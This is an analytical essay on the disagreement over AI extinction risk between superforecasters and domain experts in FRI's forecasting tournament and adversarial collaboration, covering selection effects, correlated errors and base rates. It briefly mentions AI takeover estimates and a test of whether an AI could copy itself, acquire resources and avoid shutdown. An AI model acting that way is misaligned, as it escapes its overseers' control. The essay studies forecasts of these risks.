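Even if motivated reasoning explains the gap, the experts need not be self-selected. Someone could form a belief on good evidence and then defend it stubbornly. Sceptics are also just as free from correction, because a superforecaster who puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.01% has no more reason to fear embarrassment than an expert who puts it at 30%.

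### Is the disagreement about AGI's arrival or about what follows?

The post-tournament survey can be used to split the gap on AI into two parts. The table, drawn from both of Hadshar's accounts, compares superforecasters with AI specialists. The top row gives tournament forecasts by people who also took the survey, and the other rows give survey answers.

| Question | Superforecasters | AI specialists | Ratio |
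|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 1.5 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

If extinction from AI happens only after AGI arrives, then

chance of extinction from AI = chance that AGI arrives × chance of extinction if it does

The ratio between the two groups' estimates splits the same way. The overall ratio is 8.9 and the ratio for danger given AGI is 6, so the ratio for AGI's arrival is 8.9 ÷ 6, or about 1.5. The direct answers about arrival also give about 1.5 (20% ÷ 13%). On these figures, most of the disagreement is about how dangerous AGI would be.

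AI researchers' technical knowledge should help them most in judging whether AGI will arrive, and on that question the experts and superforecasters were fairly close. They disagreed much more about what would happen to humanity afterwards, which depends more on institutions, conflict and people's ability to adapt. Experts could have held views on these matters before entering the field, as the self-selection explanation requires, but they could also have formed them by studying AI safety. This pattern therefore weakens the case that technical knowledge explains the gap more than it strengthens the case that self-selection does.

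Part of the disagreement about danger is about timing. When the deadline moves from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' estimate triples, while the specialists' rises by only a sixth. The adversarial collaboration found something similar. Its two sides were far apart on existential catastrophe by 2100, but Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics saw a 30% chance of some very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years, and the worried group a 40% chance. That question covered a wider set of outcomes, including the death of half of humanity. Still, the 30% estimate shows that the sceptics don't always give tiny probabilities for disasters involving AI.

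The split is fragile, however, partly because of the wording of the survey questions. The 0.225% and 2% are for extinction *caused by AI*. In the survey, people were told to assume that AGI had arrived and then give the probability of human extinction, without a specified cause. Their answers of 1% and 6% match the tournament medians of superforecasters and all experts for extinction from any cause. If people answered with every cause in mind, the factor of 6 may largely reflect the overall gap between the groups and be little evidence about AGI.

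Multiplying a group's median answers to two questions doesn't necessarily give the median of its members' overall estimates. Suppose three people put the chance of AGI at 10%, 20% and 90%, and the chance of extinction if it arrives at 1%, 50% and 10%. Their overall estimates are 0.1%, 10% and 9%, with a median of 9%, but multiplying the median answers (20% and 10%) gives 2%.

The samples were also small, with 78 superforecasters but only 21 to 23 AI specialists, and people tend to answer in round numbers. If the superforecasters' median for extinction given AGI had been 0.7% instead of 1%, the ratio between the two groups' estimates of that danger would have been 8.6, and differences over AGI's arrival would have explained almost none of the gap.

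The result also depends on how advanced AI is defined. Participants forecast "transformative AI", defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. Superforecasters gave this a 3.8% chance by 2070, and AI specialists gave it 15%, about four times as much. If it happened, superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% and specialists at 3%. On this definition, the groups disagree about whether advanced AI will arrive at least as much as about whether it would cause extinction.

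The specialists' answers about growth are hard to reconcile. In the tournament, AI specialists gave a 25% chance of such growth before 2100, but only five of them answered. When 23 answered the same question in the survey, their median was 5%. Yet the survey's specialists also gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2070, which was the same event with an earlier deadline. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made them think of different things than a question about economic growth did. Some people may also have changed their minds between the tournament and the survey, which ran from November 2022 to February 2023, when ChatGPT was new. FRI offered no rewards for accuracy in the survey.

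Outside reviewers also asked for more information about the statistical uncertainty. The Unjournal, which publishes open reviews of research, released *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) before the journal version of the XPT results appeared. It later used an AI model, Claude 4.5, to compare the versions with the reviewers' suggestions. According to this comparison, some changes seemed to reflect the reviews, but the journal version did not meet requests for further statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal added that the reviewers or the model might be mistaken.

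### Studies that could isolate selection

In its call for participants, FRI asked people about their views on existential risk before the tournament began. If it still has those answers, it could compare the views of applicants who took part with those of applicants who were turned down or never started.

A random sample would be a better test of selection into the study. Researchers could list everyone who published at the main machine-learning conferences in a given year, draw 300 names at random and pay enough that nearly all of them answer. They could also ask volunteers from an open call the same questions. Any difference beyond chance between the two sets of estimates would come mainly from who volunteers. The comparison would not show what kind of people become machine-learning researchers.

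The commenter who wondered whether the experts were unusually open-minded proposed adding a third group to the tournament: academics and doctoral students who work on unrelated subjects. If these volunteers were as worried as the experts, willingness to spend weeks on such a project might explain more of the gap than expertise does. The commenter also suggested giving everyone a personality test, which would help only if personality predicted estimates within each group as well as between groups.

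To study selection into the field, researchers need to know what people thought before they joined. They could ask new doctoral students in biology and computer science about extinction risk, then ask them again after five and ten years. If the students who later chose biosecurity or AI safety had started out more worried than their classmates, that would be direct evidence of self-selection. Following everyone, including those who left the field, would also show whether people who become less worried tend to leave.

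Randomly assigning generalists to training would be a faster way to find out. Half would take a long course in AI safety, and the other half would spend as many hours on something unrelated. Suppose the untrained half gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance, like the XPT's superforecasters, and the trained half gave it 1%. Training would then account for a factor of about 2.6. The remaining factor of 3, between the trained generalists' 1% and the specialists' 3%, would reflect self-selection and whatever a course can't teach. A course designed only by worried researchers might persuade people without informing them, so a third group could take one designed by well-informed sceptics.

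Researchers could use popular courses and fellowships to study both training and selection. If an AI safety program has more qualified applicants than places, it could admit them by lottery. The applicants who lose have chosen the field but have not had the training. Researchers could compare them with similar people who never applied to see how much more worried the applicants already were, and with the winners a year later to see what the program added.

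## Are superforecasters a self-selected group with a culture of their own?

Superforecasters are self-selected too. They volunteered for a forecasting tournament, kept at it for months, did well on its questions, stayed in touch with the organisers and then agreed to spend weeks thinking about human extinction. People who would have given different estimates may have dropped out at any of these steps.

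Superforecasters answer differently from other non-specialists. FRI also put the XPT's extinction questions to several hundred members of the public, and Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that these respondents gave a 5% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. Both figures are closer to the experts' (6% and 3%) than to the superforecasters' (1% and 0.38%). The public's answers changed enormously when FRI reworded the question, so 5% is a poor benchmark. Still, lack of expertise alone doesn't seem to produce an estimate of 1%.

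### From volunteer to XPT participant

The Good Judgment Project did not pay enough to attract people who disliked the work. According to Mellers and colleagues, someone who completed the first two seasons earned $500, including a $100 bonus for returning, and the average participant attempted 121 questions. That is about $4 for a question that might involve reading about Greek debt and revising the forecast for months. In the part of the tournament that Mellers and colleagues studied, 1,593 people began the first year, and fewer than half of them took part in both years and made at least 30 forecasts.

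The organisers wanted to select better forecasters. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) attributes roughly 10% of the project's advantage to recruiting and keeping them. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise anyone with the resources to start with thousands of forecasters and measure their performance. This makes sense for ordinary questions, because organisers can use the scores to decide whom to keep.

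But a tournament can also select for a temperament that happens to suit its questions. *Forecasting Tournaments* describes the winner as whoever was fastest at moving probabilities towards 0 for things that didn't happen and towards 1 for things that did, without steep penalties for being wrong. Suppose one forecaster has excellent judgment and another just expects things to stay as they are. In a quiet year, both will move quickly towards 0% on coups and wars and score well. Their scores would diverge only in a year with several upheavals.

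The tournament ended in 2015, seven years before the XPT, so FRI could recruit only superforecasters who were still in contact or had earned the title since. Karger, a superforecaster who stayed involved, is now one of the people who lead research on the group. Karger joined the Good Judgment Project while working in consulting after college, took part in later government forecasting projects as a research subject, and began doing research with Tetlock in about 2018. Karger credits some of this success as a forecaster to being a "news junkie" and some to following baseball, where unlikely results are common enough to get used to.

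### The profile of the pool

The best published profile, by Mellers and colleagues, covers the tournament's ordinary participants, not the elite teams. They were mostly well-educated American men, with an average age of 36. On a 12-item test of spotting visual patterns, they averaged 8.56, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. They averaged 2.10 out of 3 on questions whose obvious answer is wrong, about the same as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (2.18).

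This profile doesn't obviously raise or lower an estimate of extinction risk, and many AI researchers share it. It matters because people with similar educations who follow similar news are likely to overlook the same things.

### The superforecasters who declined

FRI approached many superforecasters personally and posted on the forum they use to decide what to work on next. Karger recalls three of them saying that they didn't want to take part because they thought the risks were negligible and the experts were wrong, and that they would rather do crossword puzzles or read books.

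Refusals like these bias the sample towards superforecasters who worry more. If everyone had accepted, the superforecasters' median would probably have been lower and the gap with the experts wider. If the most worried experts also refused, their absence would have narrowed the measured gap further by lowering the experts' median.

Three refusals would hardly change the median. With 89 participants, the median is the 45th-lowest answer, and adding three people with the lowest answers would move it to between the 43rd and 44th. But people who think a study is pointless usually just ignore the invitation. If another 27 had stayed away for the same reason without saying so, adding all 30 at the bottom would move the median to the 30th-lowest answer among those who took part. Nobody knows how many stayed away for that reason, or how many worried superforecasters declined for other reasons.

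Interest in extinction risk probably also drew some superforecasters to the XPT. Of those who took part, 9% had attended an effective altruism meetup, surely a much higher share than in the general public. Superforecasters as a whole may therefore be less worried about extinction than the ones FRI recruited.

### Common training, a private forum and the same employer

The Good Judgment Project's training taught many forecasters the same method. They learned to compare an event with similar past cases, extrapolate persistent trends, average several estimates and use statistical models where they existed. The training also warned them against wishful thinking and looking only for evidence that confirms a belief. Some of the first superforecasters came from groups that had received no training, but the organisers then put them on teams with people who had. Teammates shared news articles, argued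 about the evidence and criticised their own reasoning, so good habits and any blind spots could spread quickly.

Superforecasters have remained a community, with a forum of their own. Good Judgment Inc, which sells their forecasts, helped with both the XPT's recruitment and the review of Carlsmith's report. Some of the same people may therefore have contributed to several of the published "superforecaster" estimates. The overlap is certain in one case, because FRI chose the sceptics for its adversarial collaboration from XPT participants who had given very low estimates of AI risk, most of them superforecasters. Their 0.12% estimate therefore doesn't independently confirm the XPT's result.

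One result from the adversarial collaboration also hints that superforecasters take cues from one another. FRI gave participants dozens of questions about events before 2030 and asked how each answer would change their estimate of AI risk. For the sceptics, the question with the largest expected effect was whether superforecasters would change their minds. This may be sensible, since by 2030 superforecasters will have seen several more years of AI progress, and a change in their views would reflect much of what they had learned. But if each of them waits for the others to change their view, the group could hold its position for longer than the evidence justifies.

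Superforecasters don't give outsiders' opinions the same weight. Karger remembers XPT discussions in which an expert cited Toby Ord's figures and a superforecaster replied that these were "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence. That was fair, but a superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk is also just an opinion.

### Why superforecasters were better at predicting superforecasters

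In the XPT's reciprocal scoring, superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts. FRI acknowledges that high scores may reflect accuracy or just familiarity within a small community.

The evidence for superforecasters' accuracy comes from ordinary questions. Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris an experiment with three groups of 500 members of the public. The first group gave their opinions, the second could earn money for accuracy, and the third could earn money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the first. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* also reports that scoring people on their predictions of others' forecasts measures skill almost as well as scoring them against actual outcomes.

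The experiment's questions help explain why the method worked. They covered subjects such as COVID vaccinations, commodity prices and the weather, according to *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Superforecasters are good at questions like these, so the best way to predict their answers is to work out the right ones. Karger stresses that it matters whose answers people are asked to predict. Someone predicting a random New Yorker's opinion on a complicated subject might do best by answering 50%, whatever the truth. Nobody knows whether superforecasters are a good target for questions about extinction, and someone who knows them well could predict their answers without knowing anything about the risk.

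The designers of reciprocal scoring worried about deliberate cheating. *Mantic Monday 11/15* gives the example of a forecaster who phones a friend on another team and agrees that both will say 7. The proposed remedy is to have several teams whose members are mostly anonymous. But forecasters who know how their colleagues think can predict their answers without contacting them. For example, a superforecaster who expects the others to start from a base rate and adjust it cautiously can guess that they will give extinction a low probability.

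Familiarity seems the most likely reason for the superforecasters' lead, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the experts were no better than superforecasters at predicting experts. Superforecasters may also have some general skill at judging what others think. Or the experts may not have known one another well, since they came from several fields and many had probably never met. Accuracy is a weaker explanation of the difference, because the two groups did about equally well on the XPT's short-run questions.

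This is a problem for anyone who uses reciprocal scores to decide whose estimates to trust, as Clancy does. Among the XPT's AI specialists, the 20% with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 3%, compared with 12% for all the AI specialists and 2.13% for superforecasters. We should see this pattern if lower estimates are more accurate, but also if the scoring favors experts who happen to think like superforecasters, since half the task is to predict what superforecasters will say.

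### How much information do 89 similar forecasters provide?

Averaging many people's forecasts improves accuracy because one person's mistakes cancel out another's. This works poorly when people make the same mistakes. Suppose there are n forecasters whose errors all have the same variance σ² (a measure of how large the errors typically are), and that the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. The error in their average then has variance

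σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

If m forecasters had *independent* errors, their average would have an error variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the number of independent forecasters who would be as informative as the real group:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 89 forecasters and a correlation of 0.3, m is 89 ÷ 27.4, or about 3.2.

| Correlation between errors | 13 forecasters | 89 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
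|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 89 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Averaging forecasts removes only the errors that forecasters don't share. If the errors of 89 forecasters were independent, averaging would cut the typical error to about 11% of one person's. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, averaging would cut it only to about 55%, and expanding the group to 1,000 would reduce it very little further. When errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of a group of any size is no more accurate than the average of 1/ρ independent forecasters, or about three when ρ is 0.3.

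The 0.3 is only an illustration, because nobody can measure how correlated people's errors about extinction are without knowing the true risk. The formula applies to averages and FRI reports medians, but a median can't remove a shared error either. If forecasters give similar answers because those answers are right, the similarity is harmless.

Disagreement among superforecasters doesn't rule out a shared error. Their first answers on extinction from AI varied widely, so they weren't copying one another. But if a shared bias had lowered every answer by a factor of five, the ratios between the answers would be the same as without it.

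For the same reason, FRI's confidence intervals can give a false sense of precision. The 95% interval for the superforecasters' median forecast of extinction from any cause by 2100 has an upper bound only about twice its lower bound. But the interval only shows how much the median might change if FRI drew another sample of similar superforecasters, not how far superforecasters in general are from the truth.

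On ordinary questions, similarity among forecasters seems to do little harm. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) finds that the benefits of using superforecasters hold across different ways of combining forecasts, and advises managers to rely on small, select crowds. Small crowds can be enough partly because, as the table shows, 13 people at a correlation of 0.3 already provide most of the information that 1,000 would. Choosing more accurate forecasters therefore helps more than enlarging the crowd. Tournaments also limit shared errors on ordinary questions, because forecasters whose habits regularly mislead them lose their place at the top, but extinction forecasts get no such correction.

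The experts are not independent of one another either, since many of them belong to the same movement, read the same material and have the same colleagues. If their errors are also correlated at 0.3, the 80 experts are equivalent to about 3.2 independent people. The XPT would then in effect compare about three independent superforecasters with about three independent experts.

### Samotsvety

Some forecasters with strong records are much more worried about AI. The Samotsvety group, for example, estimated a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100. When the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the results of a 2023 forecasting contest, he named Samotsvety and the forecasting site Metaculus among the entrants who seemed to have lasting skill. Both have given higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The list is short, however, and Alexander may have been more likely to notice forecasters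 from communities close to his own.

Forecasting skill does not by itself lead to low estimates of AI risk. Samotsvety's estimates are much higher than the superforecasters', though both groups earned their records mostly on ordinary questions. Something other than skill must explain much of the difference, whether it is knowledge of the technology, the people they associate with or who chose to join each group.

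But Samotsvety isn't a neutral group either. Its members include Sempere, who has criticised how arguments for AI risk spread, and Misha Yagudin, who worked on Arb's review of forecasters and experts. Both have written on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people worried about extinction also write. If Samotsvety's members and the XPT's experts read the same arguments, their errors may be correlated, in which case Samotsvety's 25% would only weakly confirm the experts' concern.

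At a correlation of 0.3 between forecasters, Samotsvety's 13 forecasters are equivalent to 2.8 independent people and the XPT's 89 superforecasters to 3.2, so the XPT group's larger size gives its forecasts little extra weight.

A better test would use skilled forecasters who belong to neither community. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an FRI paper led by Mark Himmelstein, describes a short test that identifies forecasting skill without a long tournament. Researchers could give it to several thousand nurses, accountants and engineers who have never entered a tournament, then ask them all how likely extinction is. If the best scorers said about 1% and the rest said about 5%, forecasting skill would seem to go with low estimates even outside the superforecasters' community. If the best scorers also said 5%, the superforecasters' lower figure would probably have less to do with skill than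 with how they became superforecasters and whom they have talked to since.

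## Did the generalists engage enough with the arguments?

Superforecasters may also have given low estimates because AI risk was unfamiliar to them and they spent little time on it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) quotes a version of this objection from Scott Alexander, who suspected that many XPT participants had hardly met the arguments that AI could cause extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little to absorb them. If Alexander is right, part of the gap between superforecasters and experts reflects unfamiliarity and would shrink with study. The objection would also weaken Clancy's point that the superforecasters had heard the experts' case before giving their final answers, because they could have heard it without understanding it.

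### What participants remembered

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT and thought people were underrating AI, wrote that the persuasion stages dragged on for nearly three months and had mostly stopped being useful after a couple of weeks. The organisers asked each person to spend roughly 50 hours and concentrate on at least 15 of the 59 questions, and encouraged them to look at more. Fifty hours comes to about 50 minutes a question for someone who covers all 59, and a little over three hours for someone who covers 15. McCluskey would rather have dropped most of the questions and argued about when AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would pass from human to superhuman ability.

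McCluskey reported that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as more of the hype that had disappointed people before. McCluskey's main success was with someone who found it a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. That person began to think the problem might be solvable after McCluskey pointed to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, but probably had similar doubts that never came up. The worried side had failings too. McCluskey admitted to being unprepared for intelligent people who thought AI was mostly hype, and did not notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. FRI had recruited researchers from leading AI labs, so perhaps none of them were on McCluskey's team, or they said little.

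Another participant, Damien Laird, saw comments and messages decline as the tournament went on. Laird doubted that people could work through subjects this complex in written comment threads, where replies come hours or days apart, and had wanted to set up calls to explore the disagreements.

Some participants who responded to Alexander's article and to FRI's posts were harsher. One said they weren't really a superforecaster, though they believed FRI had counted them as one, and recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. A member of that group believed humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant saw forecasters say an event was more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. One forecaster gave a number below 100 when asked how many people would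 ever live in the future.

Complaints came from the opposite direction too. One participant thought most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't dealt with the serious criticisms of their view. Another, sceptical of extinction risk in general, gave up early and said the questions felt a bit like a push poll, a survey designed to steer opinion. A biology expert could not persuade the superforecasters that engineered pathogens were more dangerous than they thought, partly because FRI's rules barred discussion of hazardous details. On the AI questions, this expert went along with everyone else's predictions.

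These recollections come from a handful of the 169 participants, each of whom saw only part of the tournament, and people with a grievance are more likely to write about their experience. A few absurd answers would hardly move a median, though widespread inattention could. Even then, inattention might not have lowered the estimates, since members of the public, who had presumably thought about extinction much less than the superforecasters, gave higher ones.

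Karger, who read the discussions as they happened, accepts much of this. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that some exchanges were excellent and others "felt like two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand", and would now ask fewer questions and give the debates more structure. But Karger also points out that critics can say of any study that people should have thought for longer, and that experts and superforecasters engaged more in the XPT than in earlier studies of these risks. That is a fair defence of the XPT as research, but it leaves open whether more engagement would have changed the estimates.

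### An eight-week argument about AI

FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an *adversarial collaboration* between AI sceptics, mostly superforecasters from the XPT, and people concerned about AI. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. There had been a complaint that the XPT lacked good advocates for AI risk, so FRI recruited the 11 concerned participants partly on the recommendation of staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

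The sceptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky arguing that this century could be the most important in history, along with other material on AI risk. Most also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarise each other's views. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this risk alone.

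The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Range at start | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
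| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously than expected after the release of GPT-4. Only one cited a better understanding of a disputed point, how often other species have died out since humans arrived. Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

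People in adversarial collaborations commonly keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed 29 scholars from 13 completed projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. The sample excludes people whose collaborations broke down, so the true rate of persuasion may be lower.

### Did the two sides understand each other?

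In a survey at the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants' summary of the sceptical case closely matched the sceptics' own. Both lists included the difficulty of killing everyone, the number of things that would have to go wrong, and the lack of real-world evidence for mostly theoretical arguments. The sceptics likewise knew that the other side worried about fast progress, the difficulty of controlling AI, and commercial pressure to cut corners.

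Alex Lawsen pointed out in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list of arguments left out the first one, that *survival* also requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. If the sceptics missed this argument, they missed a central one, because it is the mirror image of their own leading argument. Someone who thinks of extinction as the end of a long chain of failures will multiply several small probabilities and get a tiny chance of extinction, while someone who thinks of survival as the end of a long chain of successes will get a large one.

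Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that understanding an argument deeply may take more than being able to summarise it, and may take longer. Some participants felt that the other side had misunderstood them. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied with how well the concerned group understood their views, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics' understanding, and three were dissatisfied. Still, the sceptics clearly knew the main arguments, and Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement when 80 did not.

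### Evidence that might change their minds

The participants and FRI came up with about 250 ideas for *cruxes*, questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change people's estimates of the long-run risk. FRI turned 33 of them into forecasting questions. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics thought this had about a 1% chance of happening, but said it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. They were generally unmoved by theoretical arguments but open to demonstrations, so more reading probably wouldn't have changed their estimates much.

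The METR question is the one that FRI expected to close only 1.2 points of the gap between the two sides. This sounds as if nothing that happens by 2030 could matter much, but the figure is an average over the possible outcomes, and such averages are bound to be small. Suppose that a concerned person at 25% and a sceptic at 1% both see a 20% chance of a discovery that makes AI much easier to control. The concerned person would fall to 5% if it happened and rise to 30% if it didn't, and the sceptic would go to 0.2% or 1.2%. The gap, now 24 points, would be 4.8 or 28.8. The expected gap is then

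0.2 × 4.8 + 0.8 × 28.8 = 24

The discovery could nearly end the dispute, but the expected gap is unchanged. This always happens when two people agree on how likely an event is and the same person stays more worried whether or not it happens, because their current estimates already account for both outcomes. A question can narrow the expected gap only if they disagree about how likely each answer is. FRI also asked about cruxes one at a time, and Karger notes that several together might change people's estimates much more, and that people may be wrong about how they will react.

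### A thousand years instead of a century

The sceptics expected AI to become very capable, whatever superforecasters had thought during the XPT. They gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. They put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next 1,000 years at 30%, close to the concerned group's 40%. Very bad outcomes included extinction and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

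The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that much of the disagreement is about timing. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics. But timing can't explain everything. Spreading the sceptics' 30% evenly over 1,000 years would put about 2.3 percentage points before 2100, almost 20 times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. The rest of the difference must come from the milder outcomes on the longer list, or from sceptics expecting the danger to be greater in later centuries.

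The strict definition of existential catastrophe doesn't account for the gap by 2100 either. Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter, objected that it would exclude most of the AI takeovers he expected, in which the economy grows and many people survive without any power. But when FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group put the probability at 32% and the sceptics at 1%.

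### Sceptics chosen for their scepticism

To join the sceptics, someone had to have put extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and given good reasons for it. The first condition was not very strict, since the median superforecaster, at 0.38%, would have met it. The second is a bigger problem for testing Alexander's objection, which applies mainly to people who wrote down a number without much thought. That condition excluded them and favored people who had already thought hard about AI. The study is therefore good evidence that well-prepared sceptics stay sceptical after another 80 hours, but much weaker evidence about superforecasters who had thought little about AI.

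David Mathers, a superforecaster who had taken part in the XPT but not in this project, drew a stronger conclusion in the discussion of the results. He argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that if one fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records after many hours, that is a strong sign that it isn't good enough. Lawsen replied that those records were for geopolitical questions that resolved within months, and that several people in the concerned group had equally good or better records. Another participant objected that failing to convince superforecasters picked because they confidently disagreed is very different from failing to convince a random selection of them. One of the two domain experts among the sceptics still thought the result was informative, because deeper study could have exposed flaws in the sceptics' early thinking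 and raised their forecasts by a few percentage points.

Mathers conceded the point about selection but answered that the XPT's superforecasters, whom FRI had not chosen for their views, hadn't changed their minds either. But neither study put unselected superforecasters through a thorough discussion. The XPT's discussion was thin, and the sceptics in the more thorough collaboration had been selected. A superforecaster who was open to persuasion but paid little attention in 2022 would have seemed impossible to persuade in the XPT and probably wouldn't have been invited to the collaboration.

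The review of Carlsmith's report comes closer to the missing test, because its superforecasters concentrated on one argument about AI, and FRI had not picked them for low estimates. They put the risk at 1%, which was well below Carlsmith's 5% but well above the 0.12% from FRI's sceptics, even though the sceptics' deadline was 30 years later.

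## Do base rates mislead forecasters about unprecedented catastrophes?

The sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration knew the main arguments about AI and still put the risk at about a tenth of a percent. Their method may be part of the explanation, since superforecasters usually begin with how often something has happened before, and humanity has never died out.

Base rates are a good starting point for ordinary questions. *Raising the forecasting waterline (part 1)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists reference classes and "a conscious status quo bias" among a few simple tools that give a novice a good start. Most governments, borders and prices change little in a few months, and most stories about why this time is different turn out wrong. There are also enough past cases to count. If governments fell in 20 of 100 similar crises, forecasters with different starting assumptions will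 all end up near 20%. If the count is 0 out of 100, the evidence rules out high probabilities but is consistent with both 0.5% and 0.005%, so the forecast depends heavily on the forecaster's starting assumptions.

### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule that covers events with no precedent. It assumes that the event has the same chance of happening every year, and that before seeing any evidence we consider every value of that chance between 0 and 1 equally likely. Averaged over all those values, the probability of k quiet years in a row is 1/(k + 1). Dividing the probability of n + m quiet years by the probability of n quiet years gives the chance that a quiet run of n years will last another m. Subtracting that from 1 gives

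chance of at least one event in the next m years = m ÷ (n + m + 1)

The XPT took place in 2022, 78 years before 2100. The table applies the rule to human extinction, using different stretches of the past as the record.

| Record | Years without extinction | Chance of extinction in the next 78 years |
|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 0.004% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 0.04% |
| Since farming began | about 10,000 | 0.8% |
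| Since the first nuclear weapons | 77 | 50% |
| Since a technology invented this year | 0 | 99% |

Humans survived all of these periods, yet using 77 years instead of 200,000 raises the estimate almost 1,300-fold. The starting assumption matters much less. A common alternative, which gives more weight to annual chances near 0 or 1, lowers the 50% estimate to about 30%.

The 99% is not credible, and it shows what is wrong with the 50%. Laplace's rule assumes that any event has an even chance of happening in the first year, so when the record is short, the result mostly reflects that assumption. The rule also gives 50% to any event that hasn't happened since 1945, so it rates a nuclear war that kills everybody as likely as one that kills a tenth of humanity, although killing everybody is far harder. The 50% therefore reflects how little 77 years without such an event can rule out. The 0.04%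 has a different weakness, because nuclear weapons existed for only the last 77 of those 200,000 years.

A forecaster can give some weight to each record. Someone who puts 98% of the weight on humanity's 200,000 years and 2% on the years since 1945 gets about a 1% chance of extinction from any cause, which was the superforecasters' median. Raising the weight on the years since 1945 to 12% gives 6%, the experts' median. The XPT's participants may not have reasoned this way, but a sixfold gap could come from a fairly modest disagreement about whether the modern era should be its own reference class.

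### Normalcy bias, low priors and changed conditions

People who think superforecasters underestimate extinction risk sometimes accuse them of normalcy bias. In disaster psychology, this means disbelieving or playing down a warning when a disaster is close. For example, an office worker might smell smoke, assume the alarm is a drill and finish an email. XPT participants considered extinction risk for months without facing an imminent disaster, so their low estimates are poor evidence of normalcy bias. The early weeks of COVID-19 are a better test, because forecasters had real warnings to react to.

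A low estimate can also be a considered judgment. Someone may listen to a warning, ask how often similar warnings have come true and settle on 1%. They may be wrong, but they haven't failed to notice the danger. We would expect them to be able to name the evidence that would change their mind. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration showed that they could when they answered the METR question.

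A more serious charge is that superforecasters keep using an old frequency after the process behind it has changed. An insurer would make this mistake by pricing flood cover from a century of river records after someone had removed the dam upstream. Even a careful forecaster who follows the news every day can make it. Karger and colleagues partly anticipated the problem in their 2022 design paper, which proposed that forecasters practise in simulated worlds. One exercise would be to distinguish stable systems, which correct themselves after a disturbance, from unstable ones, in which a disturbance reinforces itself and can quickly get out of control. Past frequencies are a good guide as long as disturbances die down, but not once they begin to grow.

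### How the XPT's teams used history

The teams' written summaries show how participants handled base rates, but they are imperfect evidence about superforecasters in particular. Some people contributed much more than others, and the published accounts don't separate superforecasters' arguments from those of experts.

For natural pandemics, the teams had a historical rate to work with. Williams reports that they most often put the annual chance of a pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity within five years at 0.3% to 0.35%, which compounds to roughly 20% to 24% by 2100. Most forecasters then went lower to account for changed conditions. They cited antibiotics, vaccines and disease surveillance, and one team noted that many of the worst epidemics had struck people with no previous exposure to the disease, as smallpox did in the Americas. They also listed changes that increase the danger,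 such as faster travel and ageing populations, but often didn't say how they had weighed these against the improvements.

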